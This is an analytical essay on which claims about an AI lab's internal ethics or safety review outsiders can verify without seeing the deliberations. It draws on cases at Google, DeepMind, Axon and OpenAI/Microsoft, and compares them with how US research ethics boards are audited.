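# What outsiders can verify about an AI lab's internal ethics review without seeing it

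## What does a lab claim when it says a decision passed ethics review?

An AI lab's internal ethics review is any standing process the lab uses to decide whether a research project, a model release or a customer's use of its models is acceptable. Labs seldom use the phrase. OpenAI refers to safety and security, and Google to launch reviews. Safety sign-off counts as ethics review here because the people who sign decide whether a risk to others is worth taking. They meet in private, and most of their papers stay confidential. Outsiders are anyone without a right to attend the review or read its papers, which includes the public, customers, researchers, legislators and most regulators. They usually get a short statement that a review took place, and its value depends on which parts of it they could check.

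### Who does the reviewing

The weakest form of ethics review is an advisory board of people from other organisations, whose advice the lab is free to ignore. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would establish a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025).

An internal committee is made up of the lab's own staff. At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to the lab's *Responsibility & Safety* web page, the council's job is to evaluate research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles and to advise the teams doing the work. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems.

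A safety sign-off applies to one particular release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on the models go through other reviews. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs and whether it is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A statement that a model "went through" the advisory group would therefore be true even if the group had advised against the release.

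The strongest form is a board committee with power to stop a release. OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with authority only to make recommendations, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the power to delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic's arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board. The trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy history Anthropic (2026) keeps online.

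Outsiders can infer little about a committee's powers from its name. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners, eight of whom worked with an internal board that reviewed algorithms. Three of those eight boards had no decision power. The sample is small, and most of the boards were in health and finance.

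People who propose ethics review for AI often have in mind the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve much research on human subjects in the United States before it starts. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) explains that federal rules require an IRB to have at least five members, including one unaffiliated with the institution. The rules also bar members with a conflict of interest and set criteria for approval, such as risks that are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. AI labs' own review bodies have no such common rules.

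### Seven claims in one sentence

A hypothetical lab releases a model on a Thursday and posts one line saying that its safety committee examined the model and, on Tuesday, approved its release. The lab's written rules require all five committee members to read the full test report before they vote. The committee approved the release on one condition, that a filter against hacking requests stay on for every customer.

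A reader of that one line will naturally take it to imply seven things.

| Claim | The question an outsider would ask |
|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a standing body or process, or did someone improvise one? |
| Coverage | Did every case that should have gone to review go there? |
| Timing | Did the review finish before the lab acted? |
| Procedure | Did the reviewers follow the lab's written rules? |
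| Independence | Could the reviewers have said no without paying for it? |
| Reasoning | Are the published reasons the ones that decided the matter? |
| Effect | Did the lab carry out what the reviewers decided? |

Real statements can be vaguer than the invented one. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven points about the model's dangers, tests and safeguards and referred readers to a longer system card. None of the seven points identifies the body that approved the release or the date of its approval.

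The claim that a review committee exists is harder to check than it looks. Suppose the invented lab quietly dissolved its committee in the spring, and on Tuesday a manager called the five former members, who read the report, argued and voted as they used to. The meeting was in order, but the lab no longer had a standing process, and nobody is bound to call them next time. A similar question arose in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and a day later added the company's flat denial. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biological and cyber risk, so they disagreed largely about whether that arrangement still counted as the team.

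A lab can truthfully say that a model passed ethics review even if its engineers have spent months using a stronger internal model that nobody sent to the committee. The statement doesn't reveal this gap, so outsiders also need to know which models the lab's rules require the committee to review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, applies to models it has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones. Critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring point out in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) that the older Preparedness Framework does cover internal deployment, but that OpenAI has never said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" matter, the category over which its board committee has approval rights. Among the boards that Hadley and colleagues studied, four reviewed every algorithm, two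 of them in proportion to risk, and one reviewed only what developers chose to submit.

Timing alone fails if three large customers had the model on Monday, before the vote. The vote was genuine, but it ratified a release that had already begun. Anthropic itself disclosed a much milder lapse in October 2024. It had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its own policy ran out, a delay that hardly matters. The company said the delay had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

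The same disclosure describes a procedural failure, in which some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt. In the invented case, the equivalent would be two committee members reading a two-page summary instead of the full report. Outsiders can ask whether a lab followed its procedure only if it has published rules precise enough to show when it hasn't. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the governance section that the lab added to its framework in April 2026 to be thin. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for the "Critical" level of capability, so the company had intended to update it before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability before it had finished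 the update. It had announced new safeguards and a revision in August, but reviewers had no finished standard to apply at the time of the rating.

Independence depends on what the reviewers stood to lose by refusing approval. A committee chair whose bonus depends on a launch before the end of the quarter is not independent, even if she voted honestly and the rest of the lab's statement is true. Outsiders can check some of this from public information about who holds which positions. Not For Private Gain found that everyone on the OpenAI nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to oversee, and that two new directors run businesses that are notable OpenAI customers. The company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware call for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation appears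 to have met this requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and government adviser, who will join the safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, which could be read as a sign of expertise or of closeness to the company.

A lab's published reasons for a decision may differ from the reasons its reviewers approved it. A lab might announce that tests showed low risk when the reviewers thought the risk considerable and approved because a competitor had just released something equally dangerous. Anthropic's current policy openly addresses this situation by requiring its risk reports to give the company's reasoning for going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly what the model adds to existing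 danger. If a decision rests partly on the marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Outsiders can criticise the published reasoning, but they cannot tell from it whether the same reasoning persuaded the people who approved the decision.

The review's effect comes last, after the decision has been made. If the invented lab's sales team switches off the hacking filter for one big customer a week after the release, the committee's condition has failed, even though the committee did everything right. Evidence of effect is scarce. The best recent evidence is Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman. He said that OpenAI's committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony makes it hard to argue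 that the committee has no effect, but as Not For Private Gain observes, the public still does not know when the committee used this power or why. One of the finance boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues measured its success by the absence of public failures, but a board that everyone ignored could also do well on that measure for years.

### Why labs keep the deliberations closed

Labs have real reasons for secrecy. The file on a new model describes how the lab built and tested it, which competitors would like to know. It may also contain information that people could use to do harm. For example, OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing, and a list of those that still worked would help attackers. Anthropic kept its 2024 outline of planned security measures general so as not to weaken its defences.

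Review records contain personal data because labs test models partly on requests from real users, and a dispute over a customer's use may also involve named employees on both sides. A lab that shows outsiders its lawyers' advice risks losing the legal privilege that protects confidential exchanges between lawyer and client. Disclosure is riskier now that OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it fails to follow its own governance framework, because a memo in which a reviewer doubts that the company is complying could become evidence. Reviewers who expect their words to be published may also soften an objection or not write it down, though how much secrecy improves frankness is an empirical question.

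These reasons justify secrecy about some of the seven claims far better than others. They apply most strongly to the reasoning, because the arguments for and against a release contain the secrets, exploits and legal advice, and much less to the rest. Once a model is out, the date of the vote and the number of members present are of little use to a competitor or a hacker. The number of cases reviewed might hint at unannounced projects, but a yearly total would reveal almost nothing. A lab that withholds such facts along with the minutes needs another reason.

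### Seeing, verifying and trusting

Outsiders can see a deliberation by sitting in the room or reading the minutes. They verify a claim about it by checking the claim against evidence that does not depend on the lab's word, which sometimes requires no access to the deliberation. For example, a customer who can prove that she had the model on Monday can refute the invented lab's timing claim without reading the minutes. Even with access, an outsider may be unable to verify a claim. Complete minutes of the Tuesday meeting could not establish coverage, because a model that nobody submitted would not appear in them. The minutes alone could not establish timing either, since someone might have typed them up on Friday.

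Often neither is possible, and outsiders have to trust somebody who saw the material. Kolter's testimony requires this kind of trust. He spoke under oath, which adds some credibility, but he was describing the work of a committee he chairs. Assessors from outside the company are a more promising source. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. That remit concerns the models and their controls more than the minutes of release decisions. Even if an assessor read the invented lab's minutes and reported that the vote was proper, the public would still need to know who chose the assessor, which papers the lab handed over, and what the assessor was free to publish.

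## What did failed and disputed AI ethics boards let outsiders see?

Most of the evidence comes from boards that collapsed, lost a public argument or ended up in a court case, because a board that works quietly leaves little for outsiders to study. The examples involve Google, its London lab DeepMind, the police-equipment maker Axon, and OpenAI together with Microsoft. In each case outsiders knew, or had reason to believe, that a review body existed, but the cases differ in how much else anyone could check and how long other details took to become public.

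### Google's council and DeepMind's two boards

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of eight outside experts who would advise it on hard cases under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) included the members' names and posts, a schedule of four meetings starting in April, and a plan to publish a report summarising the discussions. It did not include Google's criteria for choosing the members or any commitment to act on their advice.

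Several of the dozen experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* complained about these gaps. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that the public can't tell whether a board is a rubber stamp unless the company publishes the selection criteria and the board's responsibilities. Irina Raicu, who runs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products.

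The council never met. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, announced on Twitter that he was declining his seat. O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that more than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. On April 4, Google ended the council in a note added to its announcement and promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions", which is too vague for anyone to check.

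Since the council reviewed nothing, the claims about coverage, timing, procedure, reasoning and effect never came up. Outsiders could check that the council existed, which it did for nine days, and could partly check its independence by looking up the members and where they worked. Publishing the names was the most transparent thing Google did, and it also caused the council's collapse. A company that wanted to avoid the same embarrassment could keep its members' names secret.

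When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, press reports described an ethics board as one of the founders' conditions for the sale. Neither company published a list of members, a charter or a single decision, so outsiders had nothing to check. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a confidential agreement gave the board ultimate legal control over any artificial general intelligence the lab might build. If so, this was on paper the most powerful AI ethics board anywhere, yet outsiders could confirm its existence only through leaks. Employees don't seem to have been counting on it. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed an internal letter, which TIME reported that August, asking for a new governance body to keep the lab's technology away from military customers.

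DeepMind's health division took nearly the opposite approach. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, who published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. The reviewers could commission their own examinations, including a security test of the division's systems, and they criticised the company in print, for example over how little the public knew about its business model. Outsiders could read the reviewers' own reasoning and compare the two reports. The panel was wound up after DeepMind announced in November 2018 that the health team would move to Google.

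The public learned of the division's most serious problem from the press, not from these reports. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients to develop an app for detecting kidney injury. New Scientist disclosed the extent of the arrangement in April 2016, and the UK's data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the law. The reviewers can't be blamed for missing the transfer, because the hospital and the lab agreed to it in 2015, before the panel existed. But anyone relying only on the annual reports would have learned about it more than a year after the article appeared.

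### The plan that Axon's board never reviewed

Axon, best known for the Taser, isn't an AI lab, but its AI ethics board is worth examining because its members wrote their own account of what went wrong. The advisory board's members came from outside the company and included law professors and civil liberties advocates. In spring 2022, Axon asked the board about a pilot study of drones carrying Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where they might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need, and it had begun to write a public report on the proposal and its deliberations.

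On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Nine board members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had pleaded with the company to pull back, that it had broken its commitment to consult them, and that they had warned for years against this kind of real-time surveillance.

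When Axon announced its plan, an outsider could see that the company had an ethics board and that the board took an interest in drones. The board had reviewed the pilot but not the plan, and only someone who knew what it had received could have spotted the gap. If Axon had said that its board had reviewed the Taser drone, the statement would have been true of the pilot but badly misleading about the plan. Eight people had voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so unless one of the nine had not voted, at least one had been willing to let the pilot go ahead. That makes it harder to dismiss the resignations as a protest by people who wanted no Taser drones at all.

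Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called it unfortunate that the ethics board members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. He had presented the Taser drone announcement as the start of a public dialogue. Barry Friedman, a law professor who signed the resignation statement, replied that this was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said Axon had time to ask the board, since by the company's best estimate the drone was a couple of years away. Neither of Smith's remarks contradicts the nine members' central complaint that Axon had not consulted the board about the new plan. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that Axon halted the project on the day they resigned.

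### Who approved GPT-4 before people used it?

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels above which a model needed review before its first release or its use in a product. Their teams prepared detailed documents for the board on each model's risks. Microsoft said several models, including GPT-4, had been through the process.

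Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the board had approved it. A reader of the statement to the summit would naturally conclude that the approval came before any public use. The statement can be accurate that the board existed and that GPT-4 was reviewed, while leaving out the premature test.

Outsiders had part of the evidence early. In February 2023 the New York Times published a conversation in which Bing's new chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for a reporter. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be how the testing began, but the statement didn't mention that a later stage had involved GPT-4. The users could prove that they had talked to a chatbot, but they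 couldn't tell which model was behind it or whether a committee had approved that model. Showing that the test came before approval would have required the dates of both.

The missing part came from a former OpenAI employee who raised the matter, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent to Sam Altman in August 2024. They wrote that the press pursued it and that Microsoft first denied the test and then admitted it. Microsoft must have made the admission before the letter was sent (Warren and Trahan, 2024), although Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places it after an investigation of Altman that the New Yorker published in April 2026.

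It is less clear who was at fault. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, the more basic weakness was that one of the board's two parent companies could ignore the board. OpenAI's directors had a different grievance. According to the New Yorker, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The public accounts don't settle whether he knew of the test at that point, which matters a great deal. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

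Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave sworn testimony about the Indian test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, with safety processes that people could rely on it to follow. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That comparison has no bearing on when the board approved GPT-4, though it may be a fair point against Musk.

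In late 2022, Sam Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays this account from posts by Ronan Farrow, one of the two New Yorker reporters, so it is several steps removed from the events. If the account is accurate, Toner could find the problem without sitting in on the panel's discussions, just by comparing a claim of approval with paperwork she was entitled to request as a director.

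The other dispute is about a model that allegedly skipped the board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and contended that Altman had released it without a safety review. He put this to Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. Piedmont Exedra explained that Schizer was assuming the lawyer's facts were true, so his answer is evidence of what a nonprofit board ought to do but adds nothing to Murati's account of what happened.

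Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to lie, although she risked a perjury charge if she did. OpenAI's broader response was that the lawsuit was an attempt to undermine a competitor to xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. That may explain why Musk sued, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went to the board. Knowing when the board approved each model and when outsiders first used it would do much to resolve these questions.

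Outsiders also lacked much more basic information. In August 2024, when the Deployment Safety Board's process was about three years old, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, still had to ask OpenAI what level of capability triggered a review and how the board reached its decisions. They also asked who could veto a release and when that veto could be overruled, and requested a list of every time a product had bypassed the safety process. OpenAI's directors were better placed than any legislator to get information, but Toner, who had been one of them, said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, according to Fortune (2024).

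### The boards that could publish

Axon's board and DeepMind Health's reviewers could address the public directly. Google's council had less freedom to do so, because Google planned to publish the summary of the council's discussions itself, though it encouraged members to share general lessons. DeepMind's 2014 board and the Deployment Safety Board published nothing, so the public had to rely on what the companies said about them. Meta's Oversight Board, which is not an AI review board, goes further than any of these by publishing its decisions on individual pieces of content.

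Outsiders got better information about Axon's board than about the Deployment Safety Board. Within four days of the announcement that provoked them, Axon's members gave a vote count, the limits of the proposal they had voted on, and a list of earlier decisions they believed they had influenced. Nobody has published a vote count for any decision of the Deployment Safety Board, and even the fact that GPT-4 ran in India without approval took about two years to come out.

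The right to publish may not explain all of this, because the boards that could publish were also made up of outsiders, who had careers elsewhere and could annoy the company without risking their livelihoods. The Deployment Safety Board, by contrast, belonged to the two companies whose releases it reviewed. An employee who has the right to publish a dissent may never use it. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a right to publish from the effect of having members who don't depend on the company for a living.

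The ability to publish did not protect a board from the company either. DeepMind Health's panel disappeared in a reorganisation, and Axon bypassed its board. But publication made both events visible. The DeepMind Health panel's third annual report never appeared, and anyone who had read the first two could notice that it was missing. If DeepMind's 2014 board had stopped meeting after a year, outsiders would have had no missing report to alert them.

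### Did outsiders learn mostly from resignations, leaks and lawsuits?

Outsiders did get to see the worst failures. The table shows what came to light in four of the cases, how, and how long it took.

| What came out | How | Delay | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Google's council | Company announcement | None | Existence, independence |
| Criticisms by DeepMind Health's reviewers | Annual reports | Up to about a year | Reasoning |
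| Axon's failure to consult its board on the new plan | Resignation statement | Four days | Coverage |
| Axon's 8–4 vote against the pilot | Resignation statement | A few weeks | Effect |
| GPT-4's use in India before approval | Former employee, then the press | About two years | Timing |
| Missing approvals for features of an OpenAI model | A director's request, then the press | More than two years | Procedure |
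| Alleged false legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo | Sworn testimony | About two and a half years | Coverage |

Official channels supplied names and reasoning, but outsiders learned of every breach of timing or coverage from someone who broke with the company or testified under oath. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company can publicize a flattering list of members but has little reason to announce that it skipped its own committee.

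This pattern comes from a heavily selected sample, because these boards are famous for having failed. If another lab's committee met every month, saw every model and got its way, it would produce no resignations and probably no lawsuits. The cases show how failures come to light, but very little about how common they are. This is why Warren and Trahan's request for a complete list of bypassed reviews mattered. Three alleged lapses would be a much higher failure rate if the Deployment Safety Board handled five models than if it handled a hundred, and the public doesn't know which number is closer.

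Axon also complicates the explanation, because its board was already writing a public report on the pilot when the company made its announcement. The vote might well have become public without any resignations, though they revealed it sooner and drew far more attention to it.

Disclosures of this kind are also much better at refuting a lab's claim than at supporting one. One former employee can establish that GPT-4 ran in India too early, but other employees' silence cannot establish that every other model waited for approval, especially when they have a financial reason to stay silent. OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they criticised the company, according to Warren and Trahan. OpenAI dropped the practice only after it became public in 2024, so outsiders could not safely conclude from a lack of complaints before then that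 employees had none.

### Ethics washing

Critics of these boards often accuse companies of ethics washing. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, described it to O'Brien and Lerman as pretending to do ethical things to reach another end, such as avoiding regulation. Liz O'Sullivan, who left the AI company Clarifai over its work for the Pentagon, was suspicious of any oversight body without the authority to restrain the company. She said companies with such bodies seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". The technology writer Adam Greenfield told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't imagine any advisory panel's recommendation standing in the way of what the market demands.

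Defenders of ethics boards usually concede that the boards can advise a company but not control it. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed that the chief executive ultimately decides which suggestions to adopt. He still thought that companies' efforts to study AI ethics and seek advice on it were, overall, "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though he thought it was too early to judge them until companies had put the advice into practice. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had accepted a seat on Google's council, argued that companies worry about liability and need to show that they tried to build their products properly. A company that fears being sued has a reason to look for problems before release, but it can also want a board mainly as proof that it tried.

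The charge is partly about motive, which outsiders can't observe, but they can sometimes observe whether a board changed what the company did. Axon's departing members still credited the board with getting the company to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, promote legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The facial recognition decision is the best evidence of the four, because the board published its recommendation in June 2019 and Axon publicly accepted it, so outsiders could check the products against both statements. For the other three, the public largely has the members' word that the board made the difference. The same is true of the two delays that Kolter described in his testimony about OpenAI's present safety committee.

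Greenfield's claim is therefore too strong, at least about Axon. The evidence better supports a weaker version, that companies follow advice until it conflicts with something they badly want. The same members acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before, and when it wanted to announce the drone, it didn't ask for their advice on the new plan. The India test fits too, if OpenAI did advise against it. But outsiders can seldom tell how much a company wanted what it gave up. Axon may have had commercial reasons to avoid facial recognition in 2019, in which case it gave up little by following the board's advice.

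Several of the critics wanted boards with real authority. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, said that an ethics board must be able to refuse projects. A veto would make a board more effective, but it can't stop a plan that the board never sees. In June 2022, the most effective power Axon's board members had was resignation, which they could use only once. Axon had dismissed their private pleas but halted the drone project within hours of the resignations, though public anger at the announcement may have contributed. The members had also learned early what Axon was thinking of building and used that knowledge to warn the public. When Axon later bought a military drone maker, a purchase Reilly covers in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, those nine people were no longer there to report what the company was planning.

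## What do audits of research ethics committees check, and would they work for a lab?

The boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI did not have to open their files to inspectors. An American institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects, also meets in private, but federal officials can read its minutes, copy its records and publish what they find. Patients in a trial see almost none of this material, so they depend on the inspectors. The public would depend on inspectors in the same way if someone had the right to inspect an AI lab's safety committee.

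Two parts of the Department of Health and Human Services inspect the boards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers trials of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the department conducts or supports. Both oversee more than half of the boards.

### From registration to a published letter

A board that reviews FDA-regulated trials must register before it begins. Under the agency's current rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Part 56—Institutional Review Boards* (1981), the board must name its chair and the senior officer responsible for it, give the approximate number of studies it handles, and renew its registration every three years. A board that disbands must report this within 30 days. Registration is a way to check that a review body exists. A similar rule would have required the invented lab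 to disclose that it had dissolved its committee in the spring.

The number of studies reported for each board is unreliable evidence of coverage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the register for *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) and found that 96 organisations had entered identical figures for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. One organisation with eight boards had entered their combined total for each one. OHRP did not verify the numbers.

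The FDA has a better check on coverage, because it doesn't depend on the board's own records. A company must apply to the agency before it tests an experimental drug on people, so the FDA has a list of trials that the boards did not compile. The agency can also disregard data from a trial that no board approved, which means a company that skips review may waste years of work. The FDA's list still has gaps, since a privately funded trial of a new surgical technique, for instance, can fall outside the federal rules. Outsiders have no comparable list of an AI lab's internal models and projects.

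Auditors can use the membership rules to check procedure and, to some extent, independence. At least one board member must be a nonscientist. A majority of the members, including a nonscientist, must be present for a vote, and a majority of those present must approve the research. A board of 15 therefore needs eight members present, and if the only nonscientist leaves early, voting must stop. The board's records must also list each member's ties to the institution, from employment to shareholdings. The strongest protection for the reviewers is that the institution's officials may block research the board has approved but may not approve research it has refused. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can overrule its Safety Advisory Group in either direction.

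Minutes are the main evidence of what happened in a meeting. They must show who attended, what the board did, how many voted for, against or abstained, why it required changes or refused a study, and how it dealt with disputed issues. Some boards have recorded only that a motion "passed unanimously", which OHRP and FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017) gives as an example of noncompliance. A few committees outside the United States publish their minutes, but the American rules only require boards to keep them for inspectors. The rules also require less explanation for approvals, which are the decisions that put people at risk, than for refusals. If nobody disputed an approval, the minutes can contain almost nothing about why the members thought the study safe.

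The board must keep the study proposals, its correspondence and any reports of injuries for at least three years after the research ends. An inspector can compare the dates in these files to check whether the board approved a study before it began. The files can also help show whether the review affected the research, because boards must review each study again at least once a year, researchers need permission to change an approved study except to remove an immediate hazard, and the board can send someone to observe the research.

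GAO's figures show how differently the two agencies inspect.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, fiscal years 2010–2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Organisations inspected each year | About 13% | Under 1% |
| Size of team | One or more | 8 to 10 |
| Studies examined | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Minutes read | Up to 12 months | At least 6 months |
| Observes board meetings | No | 1 or 2 |

The FDA gave its most serious rating in 4% of its inspections. OHRP found fault with the board's conduct in 52% of its routine inspections, but completed only 29 of them in twelve years. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the FDA's figure leaves out objectionable practices it considered too minor for formal action. Even so, sample size matters a great deal. Suppose a board has 300 active studies and has handled 15 of them badly. An inspector who picks three at random has about a 14% chance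 of including at least one of the 15, while a team that picks 40 has an almost 90% chance, though either would still have to recognise the fault.

The last official step is a determination letter from OHRP or a warning letter from the FDA. Both agencies post these letters, so anyone can read which rule a board broke without seeing its minutes. The absence of a letter is weaker evidence. OHRP closed two inspections in 2022 without a finding because the institutions had resolved its concerns during the roughly five years the cases were open. The letters also don't cover problems that an institution reported and corrected itself without an inspection.

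A board can also seek accreditation, mainly from the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, a private body. Accreditors examine both procedure and substance. SACHRP (2023), the health department's advisory committee on human research, says that only a small percentage of boards undergo accreditation or similar outside evaluation, which requires considerable money and staff time. The committee treats accreditation as evidence that a board met the accreditor's standards, but only as a proxy for whether the board protects people.

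### Faults that inspectors can count

In the FDA's more serious letters from 2010 to 2021, the most common faults were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. According to SACHRP, the FDA is unlikely to fault a board's judgement that a study's benefits justify its risks, and its findings tend to concern things that are easier to quantify, such as whether enough members were present.

One of the exceptions shows why inspectors might prefer counting. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites took part in a trial that assigned premature babies to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower group developed a blinding eye disorder, but more of them died. OHRP inspected the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and concluded in 2013 that the board had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks. It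 then suspended its enforcement until it could issue guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant. According to GAO, OHRP was still finalising the guidance in January 2023. Even with the records, staff and legal authority it needed, the office had not settled a disputed question of ethics in almost ten years.

### The undercover test of 2009

In an earlier, more direct investigation between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO invented a review board and a medical device company, each with made-up officials and a mailbox for an address. Gregory Kutz, who led GAO's special investigations, described the results to Congress (Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*).

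The investigators registered the fictitious board with the health department through an online form and advertised its services with the slogan "Fast Approval!". The board's president, according to Medical Device Daily (2009), was a three-legged dog called Trooper. A real company sent the board a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The fictitious device company named the board as its reviewer when it applied to the department for an assurance, the formal promise to follow the research rules that an institution must make before it can receive federal research money. The department approved the application. OHRP had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the contents were true.

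For the last part of the test, the device company sent the same study to three real boards. The study concerned a product for women recovering from surgery, and the product matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The file contained a forged medical licence, a false CV and a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device for sale.

Two of the boards asked for so much more evidence that the investigators gave up. An employee of one called the study "awful", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read and then approved the study 7–0. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast had accepted a false claim about FDA clearance that it could have checked in the agency's online database. None of the three boards questioned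 the forged licence or the CV.

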